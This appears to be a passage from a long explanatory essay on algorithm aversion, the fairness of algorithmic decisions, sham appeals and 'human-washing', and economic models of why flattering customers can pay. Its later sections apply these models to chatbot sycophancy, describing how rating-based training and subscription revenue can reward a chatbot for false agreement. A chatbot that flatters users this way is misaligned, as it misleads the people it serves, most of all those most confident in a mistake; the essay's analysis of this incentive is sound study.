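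*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It explains people's preferences by whether they see AI as more capable than humans at a task and whether they think the task calls for personal treatment. When AI seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations. In all other cases, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasts as an example of a task where people prefer AI. For skin cancer diagnosis they prefer humans, because patients want a doctor to consider their own circumstances even where AI is at least as accurate. People may also see the same system differently, as when a recruiter considers ranking CVs impersonal but the applicants feel it is very personal.

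The averages are a poor guide to any particular system. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* repeats the analysis with the tasks sorted slightly differently. It predicts that 80% of new results for tasks that should favour AI would fall between a preference for humans of 0.26 and a preference for AI of 0.66. The studies it lists also date from 2022 or earlier, before chatbots became part of daily life for many people.

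The analysis behind the 0.50 figure sorted tasks by how capable AI seemed, not by how accurate it was, so the figure doesn't measure algorithm aversion as this debate usually defines it. Sunstein and Gaffe point out that researchers use "algorithm aversion" when the algorithm is better, when nobody knows whether it is, and even when it is worse. Avoiding the algorithm looks like a mistake only in the first case.

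A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 440 results and finds a smaller average preference against AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. The effects are smaller in more realistic studies, so laboratory results may exaggerate the resistance a deployer will meet.

### Betrayal and the usual way of doing things

Fear of betrayal is a reason to prefer algorithms to human advisers, at least when money is at stake and the human might cheat. *Till Tech Do Us Part* tested this fear in an experimental financial market where a human adviser and an algorithmic one posed the same risk of betrayal. The fear made people less willing to hand decisions to the human, and their reluctance cut their later earnings by 20%. The study found no such fear of the algorithm.

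There is better evidence that people judge algorithms harshly partly because algorithms are new. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) gave 594 people a fictional case about college admissions. They described either a human officer or an algorithm as the usual method, used by the college for ten years and by 85% of colleges. In a test, one of the two then failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. Participants recommended which method the state should use in future.

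| Usual method | Still recommended humans after the human's errors | Still recommended algorithms after the algorithm's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human officer | 55% | 11% |
| Algorithm | 18% | 19% |

In one study, people forgave a human far more readily than an algorithm for identical errors when the human was the usual method, but forgave both equally when the algorithm was. In a second study, about testing loudspeakers for faults, people also judged the algorithm's errors less harshly, relative to a human's, when the algorithm was the usual method.

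But the gap disappeared mainly because people stopped excusing the human's errors. When the algorithm was the usual method, its support rose only from 11% to 19%, while the human's fell from 55% to 18%. An established human thus kept 55% support after the errors and an established algorithm only 19%, so being new explains only part of the aversion. The cases were also invented, participants had nothing to lose, and they had only read that a system was ten years old, not used it for ten years.

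### Rejecting one correct answer

The people in Dietvorst's experiments were choosing a forecaster for a series of forecasts they hadn't seen. A cook who ignores one food-safety warning or a batter who disputes one strike is responding to a particular output, and has some information of their own about it. They might trust the system in general and still think it is wrong this time.

That can be a sensible position. Take the model that is right 90% of the time and a person who is right 75% of the time, answering yes-or-no questions, and assume that their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases they disagree about 30 times, and the model is right in 22 or 23 of those. So the person should usually give way. But suppose that in one case she has good reason to be 95% sure. If the model disagrees, the relevant probabilities are:

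- The model is right and she is wrong: 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045
- The model is wrong and she is right: 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095

She is about twice as likely to be right as the model, so she should reject its answer. The answer she rejects will still be correct in roughly a third of such cases (0.045 out of 0.14). A deployer would be wrong to count those rejections as algorithm aversion, because she used good judgment.

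*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) classed any failure to follow correct AI advice as algorithm aversion. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. By this measure, aversion occurred in 45.1% of the public's easier rounds with AI advice and 44.4% of the cadets'. The public and the cadets followed bad AI advice much less often, in 9.0% and 3.9% of rounds respectively.

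The aversion figures are probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But the percentages are based on 516 rounds, and the cadets had only about 520 easier rounds with AI advice in total. Kahn and colleagues therefore seem to have counted nearly all of those rounds, including ones where the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

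Both groups changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an AI, so even the genuine rejections don't show a dislike of algorithms. Participants may have rejected the advice because they were confident in what they had seen, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate this confidence from distrust of the system.

A deployer can use part of this design to test whether users object to the algorithm or to the advice. It can ask users to consent to a test, then give some of them the same recommendation under a colleague's name.

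### Remedies that leave the output alone

The 2015 experiments suggest that publishing a good track record isn't enough to overcome general distrust, since most people who compared the forecasts saw the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they don't see its errors. But hiding errors would be a bad policy, because it would also make it harder for users to catch faults like those that child-welfare workers caught in Allegheny County.

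For numerical forecasts, the best-supported approach is to let users adjust the model's forecast within a limit. The deployer doesn't have to retune the model and can record the original forecast alongside the user's version. After a few months, the deployer can check which was closer to the actual result and tighten or loosen the limit. In experiments, people who could make limited adjustments were much more willing to use the model. This held for two tasks, both in a laboratory and online, but the participants were not professional forecasters.

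When people want personal treatment, a deployer can explain how the system takes their circumstances into account. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists this among the remedies researchers have developed, along with letting people choose the algorithm used to train the model. The explanation has to be true, because a patient has a sound objection if the system ignores what makes her case unusual.

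Whether showing people how a model works will help is less clear. Sunstein and Gaffe treat the overall effect of such transparency as unsettled, and cite a working paper on how interpretable models may lead people to make worse decisions. Seeing how a model works could reassure users or give them more reasons to overrule it when it is usually right.

Training may teach people which advice deserves trust. The West Point cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still under way. The comparison group, drawn from the public, changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases. The cadets had taken courses on AI and military decisions, but they also differed from the public in other ways and took part three years later, so the training may not explain the difference.

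People may also become more forgiving of a system once it is the usual way of doing things. If so, a deployer can't honestly call a new system established, but it can expect some early complaints to fade. That is a reason to check whether the disputed outputs were wrong before retuning the system.

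## How a fair process changes the response to an unwelcome decision

Participants in the forecasting experiments chose which forecaster to rely on. Defendants seeking bail and employees hoping for promotion usually have no such choice and must live with what somebody else decides. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s why people sometimes accept a decision that goes against them, and part of the reason is how the decision-maker reached it.

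### Control, consistency and respect

The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker developed the first influential theory of procedural fairness from legal disputes. They distinguished control over the process, such as choosing which evidence the judge hears, from control over the decision itself. People who go to court give up most of their control over the decision but can keep a good deal of control over the process. According to *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), the theory holds that people see a result as fairer when they have more of either kind of control.

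In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal listed six criteria for a fair procedure. It should be consistent, free of bias, based on accurate information, open to correction, representative of the people it affects, and ethical. Algorithms have an advantage in consistency, but their decisions are often hard to correct, as the Houston teachers found when they couldn't check their scores.

Tom Tyler, another psychologist, put more weight on respect. In his account, a hearing shows people that an authority takes them seriously, which matters to them even if they lose. In *Why People Obey the Law*, he argued that people comply partly because they think the authorities act fairly.

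These theories differ on why people want voice. If people want it only because it might help them get the decision they want, a chance to speak after the decision should be worthless to them. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in 1990 by setting students a work goal and asking some for their views beforehand, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. So people seem to value being heard as well as the chance to influence the decision.

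A fair process only partly makes up for an unwelcome decision. In a 1985 study, Tyler and two colleagues found that the perceived fairness of outcomes explained almost twice as much of people's satisfaction with those outcomes as the perceived fairness of procedures did. A fairer process may improve a deployer's reputation more than it reconciles people to a loss.

### A provably fair division

Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, studied an algorithm whose results are fair by a mathematical standard. Spliddit, a free website from Carnegie Mellon University, divides rent, chores, goods or credit for joint work. To divide goods, each person privately spreads 1,000 points over the items. Suppose Anna and Ben are sharing three snacks:

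| | Chocolate | Crisps | Popcorn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's points | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Ben's points | 400 | 350 | 250 |

If Anna gets the chocolate and Ben gets the rest, the division has three properties:

- It is equitable, because each of them values their own share at 600 points.
- It is envy-free, because each values the other's share at only 400 and wouldn't want to swap.
- It is efficient, because any other division that gives one of them more points gives the other fewer.

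It isn't always possible to divide whole items without envy. If Anna and Ben both put 600 points on the chocolate, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other. For three or more people, Spliddit also promised each person at least two-thirds of their "maximin share", which is the most they could be sure of getting if they divided the goods into sets and chose last.

In Lee and Baykal's first study, 55 people in small groups used Spliddit to divide rent, chores, snacks or credit for a guessing game. On a seven-point fairness scale, participants rated their own result 5.04 on average, but 30% rated it 4 or lower, and 36% rated the group's result that low. These percentages include people with no strong view, since 4 is the neutral midpoint, although Lee and Baykal describe the results as "less than fair" in participants' eyes.

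About two-thirds of participants thought a fair division had to be even in quantity or money value. By that standard, Anna and Ben's division is doubtful. Ben has two snacks and Anna has one. If the chocolate costs $5 and the other snacks $1.50 each, Anna has $5 worth of food and Ben has $3.

Other complaints concerned motives that Spliddit doesn't take into account. The algorithm assumes that everyone wants as much as possible for themselves, but some participants wanted to give way to older people, people with less money, or anyone with a good reason for wanting something. Ben might be happy to let Anna have the crisps, but he has no way to enter that. Spliddit also gives everyone the same 1,000 points, so it treats a person who hardly cares about snacks as though he cared as much as everyone else.

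Some people also entered numbers that didn't reflect what they wanted. A few exaggerated to get their favourite item, which can leave them worse off. Suppose the algorithm picks the division with the highest product of the two people's points, as Lee and colleagues describe for a later study. If Ben falsely claims 700 points for the chocolate, 200 for the crisps and 100 for the popcorn, he gets the chocolate, which he really values at 400. If he had reported his real preferences, he would have received a share worth 600 to him. The algorithm has made no error, but its result is not fair by Ben's real preferences.

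### Talking it over

In the second study, Lee and Baykal asked 103 people in 33 groups to divide chores such as washing dishes and mopping, and then to do them in a laboratory kitchen. About half the groups used Spliddit, and the others had up to ten minutes to agree among themselves. On average, people who had talked rated the fairness of their own assignment 6 out of 7, while those who had used Spliddit rated it 4.76. For the fairness of the whole group's division, the averages were 6 and 4.

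In interviews, some people said their chores were fair because they had volunteered for them. One admitted to getting "the short end of the stick" but blamed nobody. About a quarter of the people in the discussion groups had compromised to help the others.

The study doesn't show how much of the difference came from the process, because the groups that talked may also have divided the work better. They could take skill into account. One participant, for example, chose to make lemonade because he had juiced a lot of lemons in restaurant kitchens. A cleaner test would give two groups the same chores and vary only what each group was told about how the chores were assigned.

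Discussion also favours some people over others. Participants who described themselves as influential in groups thought discussion produced a much fairer result for the group than Spliddit did, while less influential participants rated the two about the same. In the first study, 14 of the 55 participants liked Spliddit because it could spare people awkward conversations. A deployer that replaced the algorithm with discussion might mostly please the people who are influential in groups.

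### Explaining the result and letting people change it

In the 2019 study, Lee and colleagues kept the algorithm and changed what happened after it had produced a result. They asked 71 people in 23 groups to divide snacks that they would take home, and to rate the fairness of the division three times:

1. After seeing Spliddit's result.
2. After an explanation of how the algorithm worked and a table of everyone's points and items.
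3. After trying other divisions on screen and discussing as a group whether to change the result.

The explanation raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. One woman had wondered whether the other person had let her have more items because of her sex, and the table showed that he had wanted only particular items. Other participants found that someone in their group had received items worth far fewer points than everyone else's. Their ratings fell because their complaints were now better informed. A deployer that gives honest reasons should expect some ratings to fall, and shouldn't take this as proof that the explanation was bad.

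After the third step, every group considered the division fair, although only 22% had changed it. As with adjustable forecasts, people seemed to value having some control even when they made little use of it. Seventeen participants said trying alternatives had shown them that the algorithm's division might be the best available. Anna and Ben would find the same, because moving the popcorn to Anna would give her 100 more points and Ben 250 fewer.

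Discussion also brought out facts that the algorithm didn't have. One participant thought another should have a particular snack after learning that she wanted it for a flight.

Every group went through the steps in the same order, and groups could always change the result when they discussed it. The study therefore can't separate the effect of control from the effect of discussion. People may also be reluctant to call a division unfair just after agreeing to it in front of others, and the participants had only a bag of crisps to lose.

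The table of points had two less welcome effects. In one group, someone wanted to give a snack to another person, who was glad to have it, but they left the division unchanged after a third person pointed out how far the giver's score would fall. The table also led some people to blame themselves or each other for results they disliked. One said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". That may be true of someone who bluffed, but the deployer shares the blame if its form led people to enter misleading numbers.

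### What an algorithm seems to leave out

Google's engineers once rejected a proposal to use algorithms in hiring and promotion decisions, even though managers could show that the algorithms were as accurate as the existing method and more efficient. *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, by Newman, Fast and Harmon, describes this case and then tests how such decisions look to the people they affect.

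In the first experiment, 199 working adults read that a company was promoting or laying off half its staff. Those who read that managers had made the choice rated it 4.92 out of 7 for fairness, compared with 4.21 for those who read that an algorithm had. People thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers (7.5 compared with 6) and gave just as much weight to things like hours worked, but less to qualities such as leadership and attitude towards clients. The belief that it gave these qualities less weight helped explain the difference in fairness ratings, even after adjusting for how unusual the method seemed.

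Newman and colleagues then asked 1,654 employees of a large private university about a new process for deciding on promotions, layoffs and pay. Descriptions of the process differed in who would decide and which factors would count.

| What the description said | Average fairness, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| A human resources team decides | 3.52 |
| An algorithm decides | 3.35 |
| Leadership, attitude and potential count | 3.58 |
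| Profitability, hours and completed projects count | 3.30 |

The factors made more difference than the decision-maker, though both differences were small and all four averages were below the midpoint. A university whose algorithm actually assesses leadership could gain more by telling its staff so than by giving the decision to a committee.

If the algorithm doesn't assess leadership, the employees' complaint is about accuracy as well as process. They are claiming that the system lacks information that would change some results, and they may be right. The employer should test that claim before treating the objection as a problem with how the decision was presented.

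### A hearing before a machine

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked whether a hearing still has value when a machine conducts it. Americans read versions of a story in which a man named John Smith was refused a refund for a camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The versions also differed in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. Every version described the decision-maker as highly competent. In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions.

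| Change in perceived fairness, on a seven-point scale | First study, all three cases (1,710 people) | Second study, bail only (5,086 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Reasoning that people could follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

A hearing made both human and algorithmic judges seem fairer, and the larger study found no significant difference in the size of the effect. In that study, the gains from a hearing and from clear reasoning add up to about the size of the gap between human and algorithmic judges. An algorithm used with both therefore seems roughly as fair as a human judge who offers neither. But a human judge who offers both still seems fairer, so a court that already holds hearings and gives clear reasons couldn't close the gap this way.

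Chen and colleagues also explored why people preferred human judges. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than doubts about whether it understood John or gave him a voice. If so, evidence of accuracy might narrow the gap, although the forecasting experiments suggest that a good record often isn't enough. The participants only read about a stranger's case, and people whose own liberty is at stake might react differently.

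### A human with the last word

In a follow-up, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 people to test a common compromise, in which a human consults the algorithm but makes the final decision. According to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, some participants read about a human judge assisted by an algorithm, and the researchers varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief.

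Adding a human reviewer eliminated the fairness gap even when the review was minimal. It closed the gap fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rated AI judges as less fair in procedure and treatment than human judges, but saw decisions made by a human and an AI together much as they saw human ones.

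These results support the idea that people can accept a decision more readily when the process behind it changes. This also gives deployers an easy way to mislead people. They can make a flawed algorithm look legitimate by having someone glance at its decisions, a practice Chen and colleagues call "human-washing."

Giving a person real control makes decisions less accurate if the person is less accurate than the algorithm, as most of the bail judges were. A person with the final say can therefore make decisions seem fairer while making them less accurate or leaving them unchanged. Deployers can't tell which has happened from fairness ratings, so they have to check the decisions.

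### When voice is a sham

If the complaint is about the process, a deployer can often keep a correct decision and respond by giving reasons, hearing the person out or offering an appeal. For example, a company that moderates social media posts could tell a user which rule a post broke and let them explain the context, without loosening the rule for everyone.

Letting people voice objections can become manipulation. The students in the 1990 experiment thought the procedure was fairer when they could speak, even after the decision had been made, so a deployer might collect objections merely to calm people down. The Nation (2026) makes a similar charge against robot judges, arguing that they are meant to make people feel they have received justice although the machines "are not deliberating; they're just computing".

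Pretending to give people a say can also backfire. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues found that having a say usually made a poor outcome seem fairer, but could also make people more resentful. This "frustration effect" could appear when, for example, people who had put their case learned that others also thought the outcome unfair. Users of a public system often share their experiences, so a company that invites thousands of appeals and grants none may be worse off than if it had not invited them.

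A sham appeal might never be discovered, so the main reason to avoid one is its dishonesty rather than the risk that it backfires. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whom Chen and colleagues quote, argued that a court's judgment is distinctive because people can present evidence and reasons for a decision in their favour, and that anything that makes this chance meaningless destroys the judgment's integrity. By that standard, an appeal that can't succeed is a fraud even if people are satisfied with it.

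Organizations can still listen to people after a final decision. A bank that has refused a loan can honestly say, "We can't change this decision, but we'd like to know what you thought of how we handled it." Some people will be glad to answer. But the bank would be deceiving them if it called this request for feedback an appeal.

### Appeals that can correct a mistake

An appeal has to be able to change a wrong result, but it also has to leave most correct ones standing. Suppose an algorithm refuses 1,000 applications for a benefit, and 50 of the refusals are wrong. Two hundred people appeal, including 40 of those whom it wrongly refused. The outcome depends on the reviewer:

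| Reviewer | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every appeal | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Careful: reverses 90% of wrong refusals and 5% of correct ones | 36 | 8 | 22 |
| Soft-hearted: reverses 90% of wrong refusals and 30% of correct ones | 36 | 48 | 62 |

The careful reviewer removes more than half the errors. The soft-hearted reviewer leaves more errors than the sham does, although applicants would probably like that reviewer best. With these invented numbers, an appeal improves accuracy only if the reviewer reverses fewer than 22.5% of the correct refusals they review. Baseball's challenge system avoids most of this difficulty because cameras can settle each challenge, which they can't do for appeals at a benefits office.

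The office can still test its reviewers by mixing in unmarked old cases whose correct result it now knows, then counting how many mistakes the reviewers catch and how many sound decisions they overturn. A reviewer who approves every refusal after ten seconds would fail that test, even if applicants rated the process as fair.

The office should also look at why appeals succeed. If most of them correct a mistyped income, the rule may be fine and the form needs fixing. If reviewers keep making exceptions for the same kind of applicant, the rule may be leaving something out. Similarly, if group after group of Spliddit users gave an extra snack to whoever had the fewest points, the website would have good reason to offer a more even division as an option.

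## Why pleasing users can pay

A deployer can keep a correct decision and still give people a hearing, but that takes staff time. Telling people what they already believe is cheaper and may bring in more money. Two economic models show how it can be profitable even when customers want the truth and reason sensibly.

### A worker paid to agree

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) considers a firm that pays workers according to a supervisor's subjective judgment because it has no better way to get them to work hard. The supervisor can't see how carefully a worker investigated something, but she can compare his report with her own impression.

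Suppose she wants to know whether a new product will sell, and yes and no are equally likely at the start. Her own impression is right 70% of the time, and a worker who does proper research is right 80% of the time. She pays him a bonus if his report matches her impression.

1. If he does the research and reports it honestly, he gets the bonus when they are both right or both wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time.
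2. If he skips the research and guesses, he gets it 50% of the time. So the bonus does give him a reason to work.
3. Now suppose she drops a hint about what she thinks, and such hints are right 75% of the time. By repeating the hint, he gets the bonus 75% of the time without doing any research.

Even after he has done the work, reporting honestly can hurt his chances of winning the bonus. When his findings are favourable but the hint suggests that she expects the product to fail, an honest report wins the bonus only about 35% of the time.

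With an honest worker, the firm would be right 80% of the time, but a yes-man only repeats the supervisor's opinion, so it is right 70% of the time. She might as well decide alone, and Prendergast's model predicts that firms with this problem will centralise their decisions. It also predicts that some firms will give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest, although a worker on a flat salary has less reason to do the research.

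Training a chatbot on users' ratings creates a similar incentive, but the chatbot rarely needs a hint because people often state their opinion in the question. Judging ICE's detention tool by how often officers overrode it also rewarded agreement with them.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. In the example, the supervisor could ask the worker how likely she is to expect good sales, and pay him according to the accuracy of his answer, using the Brier score from the rain forecasts. If the hint suggests that she expects failure, his best answer is 35% when his research was favourable and 17% when it wasn't, so she can work out what he found. But both would need to know how reliable the research, the hint and her impression are, and a thumbs-up button collects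 none of that information.

### A correct answer that damages a reputation

Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) models news outlets whose customers don't know how good each outlet is. The customers treat a report that agrees with what they already believe as a sign of quality, so outlets slant their reports towards those beliefs even without a bonus for doing so. The customers' inference is reasonable because anyone with good grounds for a belief should expect a good source to agree with it more often than a poor one does.

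Suppose a user is 80% sure that a claim is true. She thinks her source is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). The source tells her the claim is false.

- A good source would say so with probability 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23.
- A poor source would say so with probability 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.44.
- Her belief that the source is good therefore falls from 50% to 0.23 ÷ (0.23 + 0.44), or about 34%.

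If the source says the claim is true, the same calculation gives 0.77 ÷ (0.77 + 0.56), and her belief that the source is good rises to about 58%. So if the claim is false, the source loses reputation by saying so and gains it by saying the claim is true.

The correction still lowers her confidence in the claim from 80% to about 54%, even though she also thinks less of the source. A deployer that looked only at her rating would miss that she learned from the correction.

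### When the truth comes out

The incentive changes if she later learns the claim was false. Her belief that the source is good then rises to 61% if it corrected her and falls to 11% if it agreed with her. The table covers the case where the source knows the claim is false and she takes its answers at face value.

| How sure the user is of the false claim | Belief that the source is good after a correction | After agreement | Chance of discovery above which correcting her pays |
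|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 53% | 12% |
| 80% | 34% | 58% | 32% |
| 95% | 19% | 61% | 45% |

The surer people are of a mistake, the more it costs to correct them. Unfortunately, these are also the people who most need correcting.

For the user who is 80% sure, whether a correction or false agreement is better for the chatbot's reputation depends on how likely she is to discover the truth. If she asks whether her code will work and then runs it, the chance of discovery might be 90%. On average, a correction then leaves her 59% sure that the chatbot is good, and false agreement leaves her 16% sure. If she asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister, she may never find out, because she can't see how things would have gone if she had apologised. If the chance of discovery is 5%, a correction leaves her 36% sure on average that the chatbot is good, and false agreement leaves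 her 56% sure.

The model predicts flattery wherever the user won't see the result, whether the question is technical or personal. Code, for example, can run perfectly and still have a security hole that nobody finds for a year. Some personal questions are easy to check, since a user who asks whether a restaurant is open on Mondays can go there and see.

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias because it makes errors more likely to be discovered. Suppose each rival the user consults gives her a separate 15% chance of learning the truth. Two rivals give her a 28% chance, which isn't enough to make the correction worthwhile, but three give her 39%, which is. This works only if she consults them, as the Reddit users did when they tested ChatGPT by asking Claude or Gemini the same question. The rivals' mistakes also have to be unrelated.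 If companies train their chatbots on similar text and ratings, the chatbots may agree because they share an error.

*Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'* (2001) gives a more optimistic account of markets, arguing that firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. It places the real problem in government, which gets no such feedback. The point about government fits ICE rather well, since the people it detained couldn't choose to deal with another agency. But the point about firms concerns those that deceive themselves. When a firm sells agreement to its customers, they suffer the consequences of bad decisions, and the firm loses money only if they trace those decisions back to its advice.

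By sharing examples, customers can also notice problems that none of them would notice alone, as they did when they posted ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. But sharing examples exposes absurd praise more easily than a slightly too sympathetic answer about a quarrel.

### Satisfied patients

Doctors make a good test of the theory, because patients rate them and often can't tell whether a treatment was necessary. The ratings matter, too. In the 2014 financial year, patient surveys made up 30% of the score in a federal programme that rewards American hospitals for performance, according to Hays (2015), in *Can patients be satisfied to death?*

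*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor or other clinician in the previous year. Patients said how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for age, income, illness, earlier medical spending and other differences.

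In the following year, the most satisfied patients had 8.8% higher total spending, 9.1% higher spending on prescription drugs, and 12% higher odds of a hospital stay. The researchers could track deaths among 36,428 people, for an average of 3.9 years. In that group, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying, though the statistical range for that figure is wide, from 5% to 53%.

Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors please patients by granting requests for tests and treatments that do little good and sometimes cause harm. They cite earlier research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new back pain. They acknowledge that a doctor can refuse a request and still keep the patient happy by taking the worry behind it seriously, though this makes visits longer.

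The finding about deaths has not held up well as evidence that pleasing patients kills them. An obvious alternative explanation is that very ill people get more of their doctors' time, appreciate it, and die sooner because they are ill. Within months, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) proposed methodological explanations in *Satisfied to Death*. Fenton and colleagues had anticipated the objection about illness, and the link between satisfaction and death grew stronger when they left out the sickest patients. But they could adjust only for what the survey had recorded.

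Xu, Buta and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the same survey in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, separating deaths that medical care could have prevented from those it could not. The most satisfied patients had a 23% higher risk of preventable death and a 26% higher risk of unpreventable death. If doctors were harming patients to please them, the increase should have been larger for preventable deaths.

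Only the first figure is statistically significant, but that difference means little because, as Hays notes, just 21% of the deaths were preventable. That leaves about 270, too few to detect an increase of that size reliably. The similarity of the two figures is the better argument against Fenton and colleagues. Of the five survey questions, only the one about spending enough time with the patient was significantly linked to deaths, which fits the idea that doctors spend longer with seriously ill patients. Satisfaction also changes quickly. More than half of the patients had moved to a different quarter of the scale a year later, but Fenton and colleagues used a single measurement to predict deaths up to six years ahead.

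Several members of the original team tested the link again in 92,952 people, counting only deaths within two years. In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019) found no link between satisfaction and death after adjusting for age, sex, income and similar characteristics. Once they also adjusted for patients' reports of their own health, the most satisfied had a 57% higher risk of death. Further adjustments for chronic illness and use of medical care didn't reduce this difference. The link appeared only in women.

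The link appears only after that adjustment, which is suspicious. One possible explanation is that some people rate everything generously. Suppose two women have the same heart disease, and one calls her health "very good" and her doctor excellent, while the other calls both "fair". Adjusting for self-rated health compares the generous rater with people who really are in very good health, so her satisfaction seems to predict an early death. This is speculation, but Jerant and colleagues also suspect that characteristics of satisfied patients explain the link.

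Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, avoided most of this problem by using different patients for the two measurements. For each of 100,743 primary care practitioners, they used insurance claims to estimate how much unnecessary care patients received, such as prostate tests for men over 75 or early scans for ordinary back pain. The ratings came from a separate and much smaller group of the same practitioners' patients, so one patient's cheerfulness or illness could not produce a link between the two measurements.

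Practitioners whose patients got more unnecessary care didn't get meaningfully better ratings. When the researchers sorted practitioners into ten groups by how much of this care their patients got, no two groups differed by more than 0.06 points out of 10 on any question except waiting times. The patients who got the most unnecessary care were about 0.45 points less satisfied with waiting times.

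This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that unnecessary treatment earns a practice good ratings overall. It doesn't rule out that granting a particular patient's request earns a better rating, because the claims don't record who asked for what, and other doctors ordered much of the care. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014), a review that Hays also worked on, found that better patient experiences generally go with better clinical outcomes and safer hospitals. So patients' ratings carry some information about quality, at least in medicine.

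Doctors may overtreat patients because they mistakenly believe it will please them. A chatbot company could make the same mistake. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, making the chatbot more sycophantic than its ordinary version didn't raise users' satisfaction, so a deployer could give up accuracy without making users any more satisfied.

### Popular professors

The evidence from teaching is better, because some universities assign students to professors at random. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. They focused on introductory calculus, where every professor used the same syllabus and exam. Each professor marked the same questions for every student, so a lenient one couldn't give his own students an advantage. All the students then had to take further courses that built on calculus.

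This let Carrell and West measure each calculus professor both by how well students did in calculus and by how well the same students did later. A professor one standard deviation above average raised results by about 5% of a standard deviation on either measure. In calculus, that was about 0.6% of the available marks.

Students gave better evaluations to professors who raised their calculus grades and worse ones to professors who improved their later results. In Carrell and West's rankings of the professors, evaluations correlated at 0.36 with calculus results and at −0.31 with later results. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth in evaluations.

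Students of more experienced and better qualified professors got lower grades in calculus but higher grades in later courses. All the professors saw the calculus exam in advance, so the less experienced ones may have taught to the test while the others taught the subject more broadly. Carrell and West say they can only speculate about this.

These students were in much the same position as a user who can't check a chatbot's advice. They filled in their evaluations before they knew how well calculus had prepared them for engineering. When the weakness in their preparation showed, they were in another professor's engineering course, and they might well have blamed that professor.

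There are good reasons not to make too much of the result. The effects are small and come from one subject at a military academy. All six evaluation questions had a negative relationship with later results, but three of these relationships were only weakly statistically significant. The ranks may also exaggerate the conflict between early and later results. Their correlation is −0.68, while the direct estimates imply one of about −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a 2008 working paper that covered other subjects as well, Carrell and West said only that evaluations were poor predictors of later achievement. That is less worrying than a negative relationship, but universities still shouldn't base promotions on a poor predictor.

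A study at a second university, Bocconi in Milan, adds some support for the stronger claim. In *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari also used random assignment and later results, and again found that more effective teachers got worse evaluations. They suggest that students rate how much they enjoyed a course, and enjoy it less if the professor makes them work hard. Rain apparently reduces their enjoyment too, since the evaluations also varied with the weather.

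### Who pays, and what they can see

A chatbot company earns more when subscribers stay longer, so renewals matter more to it than one pleasant conversation. Suppose a company charges $20 a month for a candid chatbot and 6% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays about 17 months (1 ÷ 0.06) and pays $333. If a more flattering version cuts monthly cancellations to 5%, the average subscriber stays 20 months and pays $400, or 20% more.

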